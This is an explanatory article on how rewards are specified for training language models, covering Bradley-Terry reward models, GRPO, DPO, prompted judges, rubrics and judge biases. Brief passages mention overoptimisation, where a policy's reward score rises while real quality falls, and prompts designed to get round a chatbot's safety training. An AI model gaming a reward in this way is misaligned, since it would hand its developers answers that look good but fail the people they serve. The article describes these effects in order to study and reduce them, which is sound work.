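# Fine-Tuned Reward Models and In-Context Reward Specification for Language Models

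## What is a reward for a language model, and where can it come from?

A reward for a language model is a number that measures how good one of its responses is. Developers use rewards to train a model further after its initial training on large amounts of text, and to choose among a trained model's answers. One common source of rewards is a second model that developers have trained on many human choices between responses. Another source is a general-purpose language model that reads an instruction such as "prefer short answers" and scores responses accordingly.

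Models need the further training because their initial training only teaches them to continue text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two models the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no further training, names George W. Bush and then runs on into executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops. Part of that difference comes from imitating well-written answers, but many qualities have no reference answer to imitate. For example, Lambert also asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Most readers will have an opinion about which poem is better, but no fact settles it.

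When a result can be checked, as in arithmetic or programming, a short program can assign the reward. Most advice, writing and conversation can't be checked this way. *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the other possible sources of reward: a formula that measures overlap with a reference text, a scoring model trained for the purpose, another language model, the same language model grading itself, or a group of people.

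### Policies, responses and preference pairs

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. A policy is the rule by which the system picks its actions. A thermostat's policy, in one of Lambert's examples, decides whether to switch the heater on, and it earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Here the policy is the language model whose behaviour is under training. Its input is a prompt $x$, its action is a whole response $y$, and it builds the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

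$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each depending on the prompt and on the tokens before it. A language model's designer must first build a way to measure the reward, whereas a thermostat's designer can read it off a thermometer.

Suppose a company that sells internet routers wants its support assistant to answer briefly but mention any risk to the customer. A customer asks how to restore a router to its factory settings. One response is "Hold the reset button for ten seconds." Another adds that the reset erases the Wi-Fi name and password, so the customer should write them down first. If a staff member reads both and picks the second, the result is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the preferred one. The label doesn't show whether the staff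 member picked the second response because of its warning or because it was longer.

### The training loop

Training with a reward repeats a short cycle. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reward scores each response. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers inside the network that fix its behaviour, so that responses with good scores become more probable and those with poor scores less so. The adjusted policy generates new responses, and the cycle starts again. In symbols, the change to the weights $\theta$ has the form

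$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The first factor, $\Psi$, measures how good the response was. The second is the direction in which to move the weights to make the response more likely. The weights move in that direction if $\Psi$ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

Developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from the model it started from, by subtracting from its score an amount that grows with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities. They do this because any reward of this kind only approximates what people want, and training too hard against it leads to overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

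Methods differ in how they turn a raw score into $\Psi$. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced and which is now popular for training models to reason, has the policy write several responses to the same prompt and compares each with its siblings:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Four responses with rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.28. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the best response a value of +1.41, the worst −1.41, and the middle two zero, so the middle two contribute nothing to the update. Adding the same amount to all four rewards would not change these values. A judge that gives every response seven out of ten is therefore useless here, even if seven is a fair score. The judge must be able to tell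 apart several attempts by one model at one task.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on a fixed set of preference pairs instead of scoring responses during training. It adjusts the policy's weights to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. A reward can still be used beforehand to label the pairs. According to Lambert, most of the popular public datasets for DPO now contain pairs labelled by a strong language model rather than by people. Developers can also run DPO "online", using either a trained reward model or a prompted language model to label new responses as the policy changes. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of which pairs are worth labelling in online DPO, lists both trained reward models such as Skywork-Reward-V2 and prompted GPT-5 models as labellers and evaluators.

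Best-of-N sampling doesn't train the model. The model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Every prompt therefore requires generating and scoring N responses. (If developers instead fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring responses, the procedure is called rejection sampling.) Best-of-N mainly needs the reward to rank the best response first, while DPO needs the right winner in each pair. GRPO demands more of the reward because it uses the size of the gaps between scores and needs scores for new responses throughout training.

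### Learning from the prompt

People can change what a language model does by changing its weights or the text in its prompt. Around the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, researchers found that a large language model could pick up a task from its prompt. For example, given a few English words with their French translations and then a new English word, the model supplies the French. This is called in-context learning. It leaves the weights unchanged, and its effect lasts only while the text is in the prompt. Chatbot operators rely on the same ability when they put standing instructions, known as a system prompt, before the user's first message.

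Cai and colleagues write the adapted model as $\pi_0(y \mid x, z)$, the original policy with an extra text $z$ beside the user's input, and describe the tradeoffs of adapting a model through prompts instead of weights. People can read, edit and extend a prompt. Adapting a model to many purposes through its weights means storing an update for each purpose, whereas prompts are only text. However, a prompt uses some of the limited text the model can read at once, the model has to process it again at every use, and a small change of wording can sometimes reverse the result.

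The extra text can go in the support assistant's own prompt, where it changes the answers directly and no reward is involved. It can instead go in the prompt of a second model that grades the answers. It then changes the scores, which any of the methods above can use.

### Two places for a specification

To use a reward, someone has to put their idea of a good response into a form that a computer can apply. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates this step, specifying the reward, from the later step of computing it for a given response. The specification can be stored in a model's weights or written in its prompt.

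A fine-tuned reward model stores its criteria for a good response in its weights. Its developers collect preference pairs and train a model until the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher score. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference. The most common type is a scalar reward model, which outputs one number and no explanation. The criteria are implicit in the comparisons, not written down anywhere, and they stay the same until someone trains the model again.

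A prompted judge keeps the specification in its prompt. It is a general language model, with no training for the preference in question, that reads instructions on how to score. The instructions take several forms, which people often mix:

- A description states in ordinary prose what is wanted. It may be one sentence or a long document of principles meant for every prompt.
- A rubric breaks the judgment into written criteria, often with weights. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define the reward from a rubric as $\sum_k w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$, the score on each criterion $c_k$ times its weight $w_k$, added up. Rubrics can be specific to one prompt. One that Lambert reproduces, for a request to suggest museum exhibits, has ten criteria, among them a "hard rule" that the response name exactly five artifacts.
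- Demonstrations are labelled examples. The judge sees a few responses with their scores, or a few pairs with the preferred one marked, and has to work out the standard for itself.

The distinction between specifying a reward in weights and in a prompt is not sharp, because part of the specification is always in the judge's weights, and the prompt selects from it or adjusts it. A prompted judge can act on the word "helpful" because of its earlier training, much of which drew on human feedback. Lambert notes that developers train the leading models extensively in judging specifically, because they need that ability internally and their customers use it.

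Developers also train some reward models to use examples in their prompts. *Relic* (2025), which covers Indian languages with little training data, places relevant example queries and responses before the item to be scored. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives a model labelled pairs from one type of person and has it predict that person's choice on a new pair. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train a reward model on sets of one to sixteen demonstrations and then freeze it, so that only the demonstrations change afterwards. Models of this kind are in-context reward models. Their weights encode how to infer a preference from examples, and the prompt supplies the particular preference.

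A written specification can also be trained into a model's weights. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model reads a written principle and picks which of two responses fits it better. Those choices become preference pairs, which developers train on as they would on human labels.

A fair comparison of the routes must separate three quantities: the data a new preference requires, the data already used to train the model, and the computation per judgment. A method may need little of one and a lot of another. For example, a prompted judge may need no new preference pairs for a new preference, but its makers have already trained the underlying model on a great deal of data, and every judgment requires running that model, which is often large.

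### What each route asks of the router company

The company could train a reward model on its preference by gathering real customer questions, generating at least two answers to each, and having staff who know the products pick the better one. Nobody has to define "risk" or "brief", but the staff have to label the answers, and the company has to choose pairs that separate brevity from warning about risks. If the shorter answer wins nearly every time, a reward model can fit the labels using length alone. The company therefore needs some pairs in which the shorter answer omits a warning and loses, and others in which both answers include the warning and the shorter one wins. When the lawyers add a new kind of risk next year, the company will have to collect new labels from the staff and retrain the model.

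The company can write a description in a minute, such as "Prefer the shortest answer that mentions every risk to the customer's data, money or safety." This doesn't specify whether ten minutes without a connection counts as a risk, so the judge's interpretation will depend on its earlier training and may differ from the company's. With demonstrations, the company pastes in a handful of labelled pairs and doesn't have to put the rule into words, but the judge may infer a different rule that fits the pairs equally well.

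A rubric requires the company to put numbers on what it wants, and those numbers can be wrong. In the scheme of Weng and colleagues, a judge marks each criterion yes, part or no (1, 0.5 or 0) and also gives an overall mark, while a small program checks exact requirements such as length. If the components have equal weight, the reward is the average of the rubric score, the program's result and the overall mark. In this example, the rubric gives weight 3 to correct steps, 5 to the warning about lost settings and 2 to leaving out unrelated material, and the program checks for a limit of 60 words. With invented answers and marks, the rewards for three replies to the customer with the router are as follows.

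| Answer | Rubric | Length check | Overall mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no warning | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Short, with warning | 1.0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| Long and rambling, with warning | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.50 |

The best answer gets the highest reward, but the short answer without the warning scores higher than the rambling answer with it, even though the company said that risks *must* appear. The warning has the largest weight in the rubric, but the rubric makes up only a third of the reward, and the length check counts as much as all the criteria together. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group mean, which is 0.72 here. The short answer is slightly below the mean and the rambling one is far below it, so training would push the policy away from the safe, rambling answer ten times as hard as from the short, unsafe one.

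The company can fix this by making the warning a hard rule, so that any answer without it scores zero. Because the criteria and weights are visible, the company can find the fault by calculating scores by hand and correct it quickly. But it has to think of comparing a long safe answer with a short unsafe one, which is the same comparison its staff would have needed to label for the reward model.

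## How does a fine-tuned reward model learn from comparisons?

Suppose the router company's staff label that pair and prefer the rambling answer with the warning to the short answer without it. Training has to turn this label, and many like it, into a function that gives sensible scores to answers nobody has labelled.

The statistics behind reward models come from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 model of paired comparisons, which has also been used to rank sports teams. OpenAI's InstructGPT helped make the Bradley-Terry model standard in language-model training in 2022. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI split the rankings into pairs and fitted a reward model to them.

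### From a response to a score

Developers start from a language model that has already learned to represent text. For each token, the network computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes the text up to that point. When the model writes, a final layer converts the latest hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To build a scalar reward model, developers put a linear head in place of that layer. The head multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

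$$r(x, y) = u \cdot h_{x,y}$$

Here $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt followed by the response, and $u$ is the vector of the head's weights. The weights usually start at random values, so the model's scores before training don't measure response quality.

The Bradley-Terry model connects scores to choices. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i / (p_i + p_j)$, so an item three times as strong as its rival wins three times in four. Writing each strength as $e^r$ allows scores of any size, positive or negative. For a preferred response with score $r_w$ and a rejected one with score $r_l$, the probability of the observed choice is

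$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}} = \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The training loss for the pair is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, which is small when the model gave the observed choice a high probability. The last column below shows one minus that probability, which is how strongly the pair pushes the two scores apart at the next update.

| Preferred score | Rejected score | Probability of the label | Loss | Push |
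|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |

Training adjusts the scores about fifteen times as strongly for a pair that the model ranks wrongly by one point as for a pair it ranks correctly by three. The adjustment never quite reaches zero, and Lambert notes that developers usually make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

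What one label does to other responses depends on the hidden states. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked this out for the simplified case in which training changes only the head. A single update then moves the score of any new response by an amount proportional to

$$h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_w - h_l)$$

Training on a comparison raises a new response's score if its hidden state aligns better with that of the preferred response than with that of the rejected one. If hidden states encode a feature such as "warns about losing data", the staff's label on one question raises the scores of answers with such warnings on other questions. If the preferred response was also longer, the label raises the scores of other long answers too.

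The label records which response won but not by how much. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference inside the loss, so that a clearly preferred response needed a larger score lead. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement shrank at larger scale.

### Why only differences count

Adding ten to both scores in a pair doesn't change the probability or the loss. Both responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt, so developers could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing the loss. A router answer that scores 4 is therefore not necessarily better than a poem that scores 1. The two scores aren't arbitrary, because the network shares its weights across prompts, but the training data normally contains no comparisons between responses to different prompts.

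Best-of-N sampling and GRPO only compare responses to the same prompt, so they don't need scores to be comparable across prompts. A company that wants to send customers only answers scoring above 3 does need this, because the same threshold may be strict for one question and lax for another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that annotators can also compare responses to different prompts, and that these comparisons can produce better reward models. They would also help put scores for different prompts on a common scale.

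### What more data guarantees

Minimising the average loss is maximum-likelihood estimation, which picks the scores that make the observed labels most probable. Such an estimate is consistent if it converges to the true values as the data grow. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) reports that Dykstra proved consistency in 1960 for a fixed set of items, provided the number of comparisons between every pair goes to infinity.

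Chatbot leaderboards come close to that condition. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. Reward modelling falls far short of it, because annotators typically see each response once. $N$ responses therefore come with only $N/2$ comparisons, whereas estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$. The comparisons must also link all the items into one connected network (*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, 2026), and collecting more labels on the same isolated pairs wouldn't connect them.

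A reward model learns one function of the hidden state, which every compared pair helps to fit, instead of a separate score for each response. Sun and colleagues proved that a neural network trained this way on fixed text representations will converge on the true preference probabilities if the true reward is a smooth enough function of those representations and training comes close to the best possible fit. The guaranteed rate of convergence slows as the representation gains dimensions, and language models' hidden states often have thousands, so the theorem is little help in deciding how many labels to buy.

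Both results also assume that the Bradley-Terry model is right. Sun and colleagues explain that this means each response has one true value, annotators depart from it only through personal biases, and the difference between an annotator's biases towards two responses follows a logistic distribution. The single true value is a much bigger assumption than the exact shape of the distribution. The shape probably matters least of the three, since a normal distribution gives a similar model, which Thurstone proposed in 1927.

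*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when people's preferences don't follow a Bradley-Terry model, the fit still converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real preference probabilities. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so two companies could survey the same people about different pairs and get different scores, even with unlimited labels.

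### When annotators disagree

Suppose annotators compare three answers to the router question. Answer A is terse, B is detailed, and C is a clumsier paraphrase of B. Sixty per cent of annotators like terse answers and rank the three A, B, C. The other forty per cent rank them B, C, A. If every pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The fitted model gives B a 58% chance of beating A, although only 40% of annotators prefer B to A.

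B ranks first because everyone prefers it to C. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of being preferred to the alternatives. The Borda counts are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. Without C in the data, A would rank first. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that near-duplicates like C are common because the language model that generates the responses tends to write the same answer in many wordings.

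Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the router example, A would then come first, reversing the earlier result.

The Borda count ranks answers that most people find acceptable above polarising ones. A company may want this from a support assistant, though the usual complaint is that it rewards bland answers.

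Neither rule accounts for how much a preference matters to the person who holds it. In a hypothetical case from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns from its users whether to mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users are well off and would rather read something else, the fitted reward gap is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ in favour of leaving the grant out. The gap stays the same no matter how badly the other 20% need the information. It would also be 1.39 if all users had the same tastes and each chose the answer without the grant 80% of the time.

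Annotators often disagree about which response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair, and found opposing preferences on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. Verbosity came up as a cause in about 40% of the cases, and errors in the responses in only 14% to 24%. Most of the disagreement is therefore not noise that better annotators would remove.

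The trained reward models mostly failed to reflect disagreement among annotators. One model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.79 on pairs where annotators agreed, and 0.66 on pairs that most of them called a tie. The gap between the two responses' scores was similar on disputed and agreed pairs, even after training on every individual label. A large gap in a scalar reward model's scores is therefore poor evidence that people agree.

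A reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response, instead of a single number, can help reveal disagreement in its training labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues used such a model to find where a dataset's helpfulness labels conflicted with its harmlessness labels. Penalising responses with uncertain scores then made the model much less likely to prefer responses that complied with prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. But someone still has to decide how to handle a known disagreement, and most training methods need a single score for each response.

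### Judges trained to write before they decide

A fine-tuned reward model can write an explanation followed by a verdict instead of using a linear head. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained judges of this kind with GRPO, the method described for policies in the first section. They used 22,000 synthetic preference pairs. For 17,000 chat prompts, a language model produced the worse response by answering a distorted version of the request. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response was one with a wrong final answer. Because the better response was known in advance, the training reward could be 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and nobody had to label the reasoning.

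One part of their main benchmark consists of human choices between chatbot answers, and the other pairs correct answers to test questions with incorrect ones. The percentages below are the share of pairs judged correctly.

| Judge | Training pairs | Human preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, prompted only | none | 65.9 | 65.7 |
| J1-Llama-70B, the same model after training | 22,000 | 66.3 | 72.9 |
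| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, a scalar reward model | 237,000 | 68.3 | 66.7 |

Training improved J1 by 7.2 points at identifying correct answers but by only 0.4 points at predicting human choices, where a scalar model less than half its size did better. This is probably because J1's training pairs contain no human preferences. Each pair is built so that one response is worse, so J1 learns to find faults but learns little about what people prefer.

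When a judge sees two responses at once, its verdict can also depend on which comes first. Swapping the order changed the 70B judge's verdict on 21.9% of the correctness pairs. Rewarding the 8B judge only when it was right in both orders cut these reversals from 36.8% to 28.7%. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained judges to score one response at a time from 0 to 10, with a reward of 1 if the better response of the pair got the higher score. Order can't affect these scores, but the 70B judge gave both responses the same score in 13.7% of the pairs. It ranked 65.0% of the pairs correctly, while the pairwise judge got 61.2% right in both orders.

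J1 and the scalar model in the table differ in size and training data as well as design. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, made a more controlled comparison by training both kinds of model from Qwen2-7B-Instruct on the same human labels. For the generative judge, they sampled several written judgments of each pair and used DPO to make those with the right verdict more probable than those with the wrong one. The generative judge scored 72.4% on creative writing, against 69.4% for the scalar model, and led by less than a point on mathematics and code. Its written judgments also give people something to check. However, Lambert judges that generative reward models in general still tend to trail scalar ones on reward-model benchmarks.

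### The reward inside a DPO-trained model

DPO also minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, without a separate reward model. In place of the head's score it uses

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model and $\beta$ a fixed constant. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable. Any DPO-trained policy can therefore double as a reward model at no extra cost, but it tends to be a worse one. The implicit reward consistently did worse than an explicit reward model in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024).

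One suggested explanation was that an implicit reward model has a harder task, because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. Although the implicit model could not produce any valid routes, it told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, at 98.0%.

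One proposed explanation is that the implicit reward depends on the particular tokens in a response. With an explicit reward head, raising the reward for one response also raises it for responses with similar hidden states. A DPO update makes the preferred response's own words more probable, which can make other words with the same meaning less probable, because the possible words at each position share a fixed total probability. For example, learning to favour "write down your Wi-Fi password" may lower the reward for "make a note of your network key".

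To check this, they trained both kinds of model to prefer responses that agree with a statement over responses that disagree, then tested them on paraphrases of those responses. The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing.

The effect is smaller on ordinary data, and the explicit head isn't always more accurate. These are the average accuracies across six language models after training on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset.

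| Test | Explicit head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Razin and colleagues don't have a full explanation for the last row. For a company scoring answers like those it has labelled, the explicit head is the better choice. These figures measure how well each model ranks responses, not whether DPO produces a worse chatbot.

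### What is fixed once training ends

A reward model's criteria stay the same until someone retrains it. This includes how it weighs brevity against warnings, how it balances the preferences of annotators who disagreed, and the effect of which response pairs the annotators happened to see.

Developers can still change how they use the score, for example by subtracting a penalty for length or adding a hard rule like the one for the router warning. With a generative judge, they can also edit the instructions in its prompt.

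As the policy learns from the reward, it begins to write responses unlike any that the annotators compared. The reward model has to score these using what it learned from the old ones, which can lead to overoptimisation. The usual remedy is to collect labels on the new responses and retrain the reward model.

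## How can a prompt act as a reward?

With a prompted judge, developers can change the reward by editing text instead of retraining a model. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proposed using a prompted language model as the reward function. The paper's example is software that negotiates a salary for its user. One user may want a stubborn negotiator and another a versatile one, but it is hard to write a formula for "versatile" or to collect thousands of labels from each user.

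### The four-part prompt

Their prompt joins four pieces of text. The table shows them for one of the games they studied and, as an illustration, for the router company.

| Part | Negotiation game | Router assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Alice and Bob must divide some books, hats and balls | Customers ask for help with their routers |
| User's objective | Three past negotiations, each marked for whether Alice was versatile, with a short reason | "Prefer short answers that mention every risk" |
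| Outcome | The latest negotiation, as text | The customer's question and the assistant's answer |
| Question | Was Alice versatile? | Does the answer meet the objective? |

Writing the parts as $\rho_1$ to $\rho_4$, the reward is

$$r = g\big(\text{LLM}(\rho_1, \rho_2, \rho_3, \rho_4)\big), \qquad \rho_3 = f(\text{episode})$$

$f$ is a small program that turns the latest episode of the game into text. The parser $g$ searches the model's reply for "Yes" or "No" and returns 1 or 0. If it finds neither, training skips the episode. The user writes $\rho_2$ once, before training, and after that only the outcome in the prompt changes. The learning algorithm receives only a number, so the method works with any kind of reinforcement learning.

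### One example and an explanation

The first test used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the Responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the Responder rejects it, both get nothing. Kwon and colleagues trained a small network to play the Responder on behalf of imaginary users who reject unfair offers. Depending on the user, an offer was unfair if it was under 30% of the money, under 60%, under \$10, under \$100, or anything except an equal split.

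The prompt contained ten proposals, each with the Responder's action and a yes or no for whether the user wanted that action, but it did not state the rule. GPT-3 then judged 50 new proposals. For comparison, Kwon and colleagues trained a small supervised model, with one hidden layer of 32 units, on the same ten examples. The two models did about equally well, as one might expect with such simple rules.

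They then cut the ten examples to one and added a short explanation of its label. GPT-3 stayed accurate, while the supervised model, trained on the same single example, got much worse. Without the explanation, GPT-3's labelling accuracy fell by 31.67 percentage points on average, and the accuracy of the Responders trained on its labels fell by 28.8 points.

A single label can't determine a threshold. A user who wants to reject an offer of 20% might have a cut-off of 30%, 60% or some number of dollars. The explanation supplied some of this missing information, but the supervised model couldn't use it. The result therefore shows the value of a reward that can use explanations, but not that a language model learns more from the same labels, since the two models performed about equally well with ten labels and no explanations.

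In a second experiment, the prompt named an objective, such as equal rewards for both players, but gave no examples. GPT-3 had to pick which of the four possible outcomes of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma satisfied the objective. Naming the objective improved its accuracy by 48% on average over a prompt that left it out. The improvement shrank to 36% when the researchers shuffled which payoffs went with which actions, probably because GPT-3's training text included the standard versions of these games. A short description relies on the language model having already learned the concept, and GPT-3 got the definition of one of the four objectives, Rawlsian fairness, partly wrong.

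### Negotiating in a chosen style

The negotiation game is longer, with up to 100 steps. Given three labelled negotiations with explanations, GPT-3 produced rewards that trained agents to be 46% more accurate, on average, than agents trained with the supervised model's rewards. The GPT-3-trained agents came within 4% of agents trained on the true reward. The supervised model needed hundreds more labelled examples to match GPT-3's labels.

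The versatile style was the only one on which the two judges' labels were about equally accurate. The supervised model labelled 96% of the negotiations "no", which was usually right because about 70% of them weren't versatile. An agent learns almost nothing from labels that are nearly always "no", and the agents trained on these labels did badly. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples can therefore be a poor guide to its usefulness in training.

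In these experiments the researchers wrote the users' preferences themselves, as exact rules. They also ran a pilot with ten people, who chose a style (some made up their own, such as "polite") and labelled three sample negotiations, with a reason for each label. The participants then rated how well the resulting agents matched the style on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.72, compared with 1.56 for agents trained with the same labels reversed. The difference shows that the examples moved the agents in the right direction, but a comparison with agents trained to do the opposite is weak evidence of how closely they matched what each person had in mind.

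The evidence is also limited because the games were small and the policies were simple networks that chose among a few moves, not language models writing prose. For the simpler games, GPT-3 judged the outcomes once, in a batch, and training reused its answers. Kwon and colleagues replaced "stubborn" with synonyms as obscure as "froward" and found that the wording had little effect. The quality of the explanations mattered more. Model size also mattered. Agents trained with the much smaller GPT-2 as judge were 49% less accurate than those trained with GPT-3.

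### Reading a finer score from the judge

A reward of 0 or 1 suits a game with a clear rule, but for prose it discards differences in quality. If four answers to a customer all pass, they get the same reward, which gives GRPO no signal about which is better.

A prompt can ask a language model to grade a response, say from 1 to 9, but models tend to repeat a few grades. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that Llama-3.1-8B gave both responses the same grade in 35% of pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 17%. With a scale of 99 grades, GPT-4o's ties rose to 20%.

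The judge's token probabilities contain more information than the grade it writes. Suppose it gives these probabilities to three grades for two answers:

| | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely grade | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 8 | 8.1 |
| Answer B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 8 | 7.7 |

Both answers get a written grade of 8, but the mean ranks A above B. Wang and colleagues found that the mean was more accurate than the most likely grade in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the written grades tied, the mean still picked the better response about 70% of the time.

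Asking a judge to reason before it grades can make this worse. Once the judge has written an argument for an 8, it puts nearly all of the probability on 8, so the mean adds little. Dropping the reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with the mean from 72.7% to 79.3% on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs. This result applies to grading single responses. Small models often depended heavily on reasoning first when they had to pick the better of two responses.

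### The probability of "Yes"

A developer can also ask a yes-or-no question and use the probability of the answer instead of the answer itself. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) computes the score as

$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, with the rest on other words, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Applying the logistic function to $\log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$ gives the same number, just as the Bradley-Terry model applies that function to a difference of scores. Using this score gives Kwon's method a graded reward without changing the prompt.

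Even these probabilities may leave out much of what a small model has computed. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of extracting a judgment from the same model on whether a scientific answer met a written criterion. It measured agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts using macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally. With Qwen3-8B, written verdicts scored 0.609, the Yes/No probability scored 0.756, and a linear classifier trained on the model's hidden states scored 0.864.

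That classifier resembles the linear head of a scalar reward model, and training it took around 15,000 verdicts from GPT-4o. But it learned to predict whether a response meets whatever criterion is in the prompt, so the preference stays in the prompt, where a developer can still edit it.

### Verdicts on pairs

A judge can read two responses and choose the better one instead of scoring a single response. Strong models are often more accurate when choosing than when scoring. GPT-4o, for example, reached 90.5% on RewardBench by choosing and 88.0% by scoring. But the smaller models that Wang and colleagues tested often did better by scoring.

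As with the J1 judges, the order of the two responses can affect the choice. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often 21 judges picked the first response. The gap between that rate and one half ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Frontier models were generally less biased, but recent models can still favor one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) had judges compare summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 cases, and whichever came first both times in only one.

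The usual precaution is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order, and either average the results or count a reversal as a tie. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) supports treating reversals as ties. Verdicts that stayed the same after the swap agreed with the reference answer 60–69% of the time, depending on the judge, while those that changed agreed 47–51% of the time, which is about chance.

Swapping the order of two responses doesn't correct for everything that can distract a judge. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave responses features that judges like but that don't improve quality. This reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of preferences based on separate scores. Pairwise comparison also takes more judgments in GRPO. Scoring eight responses one at a time takes eight judgments, whereas comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. Pairwise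 verdicts suit DPO better because it trains on preference pairs.

### Adding up a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have a judge check each criterion of a rubric separately and take the weighted average:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

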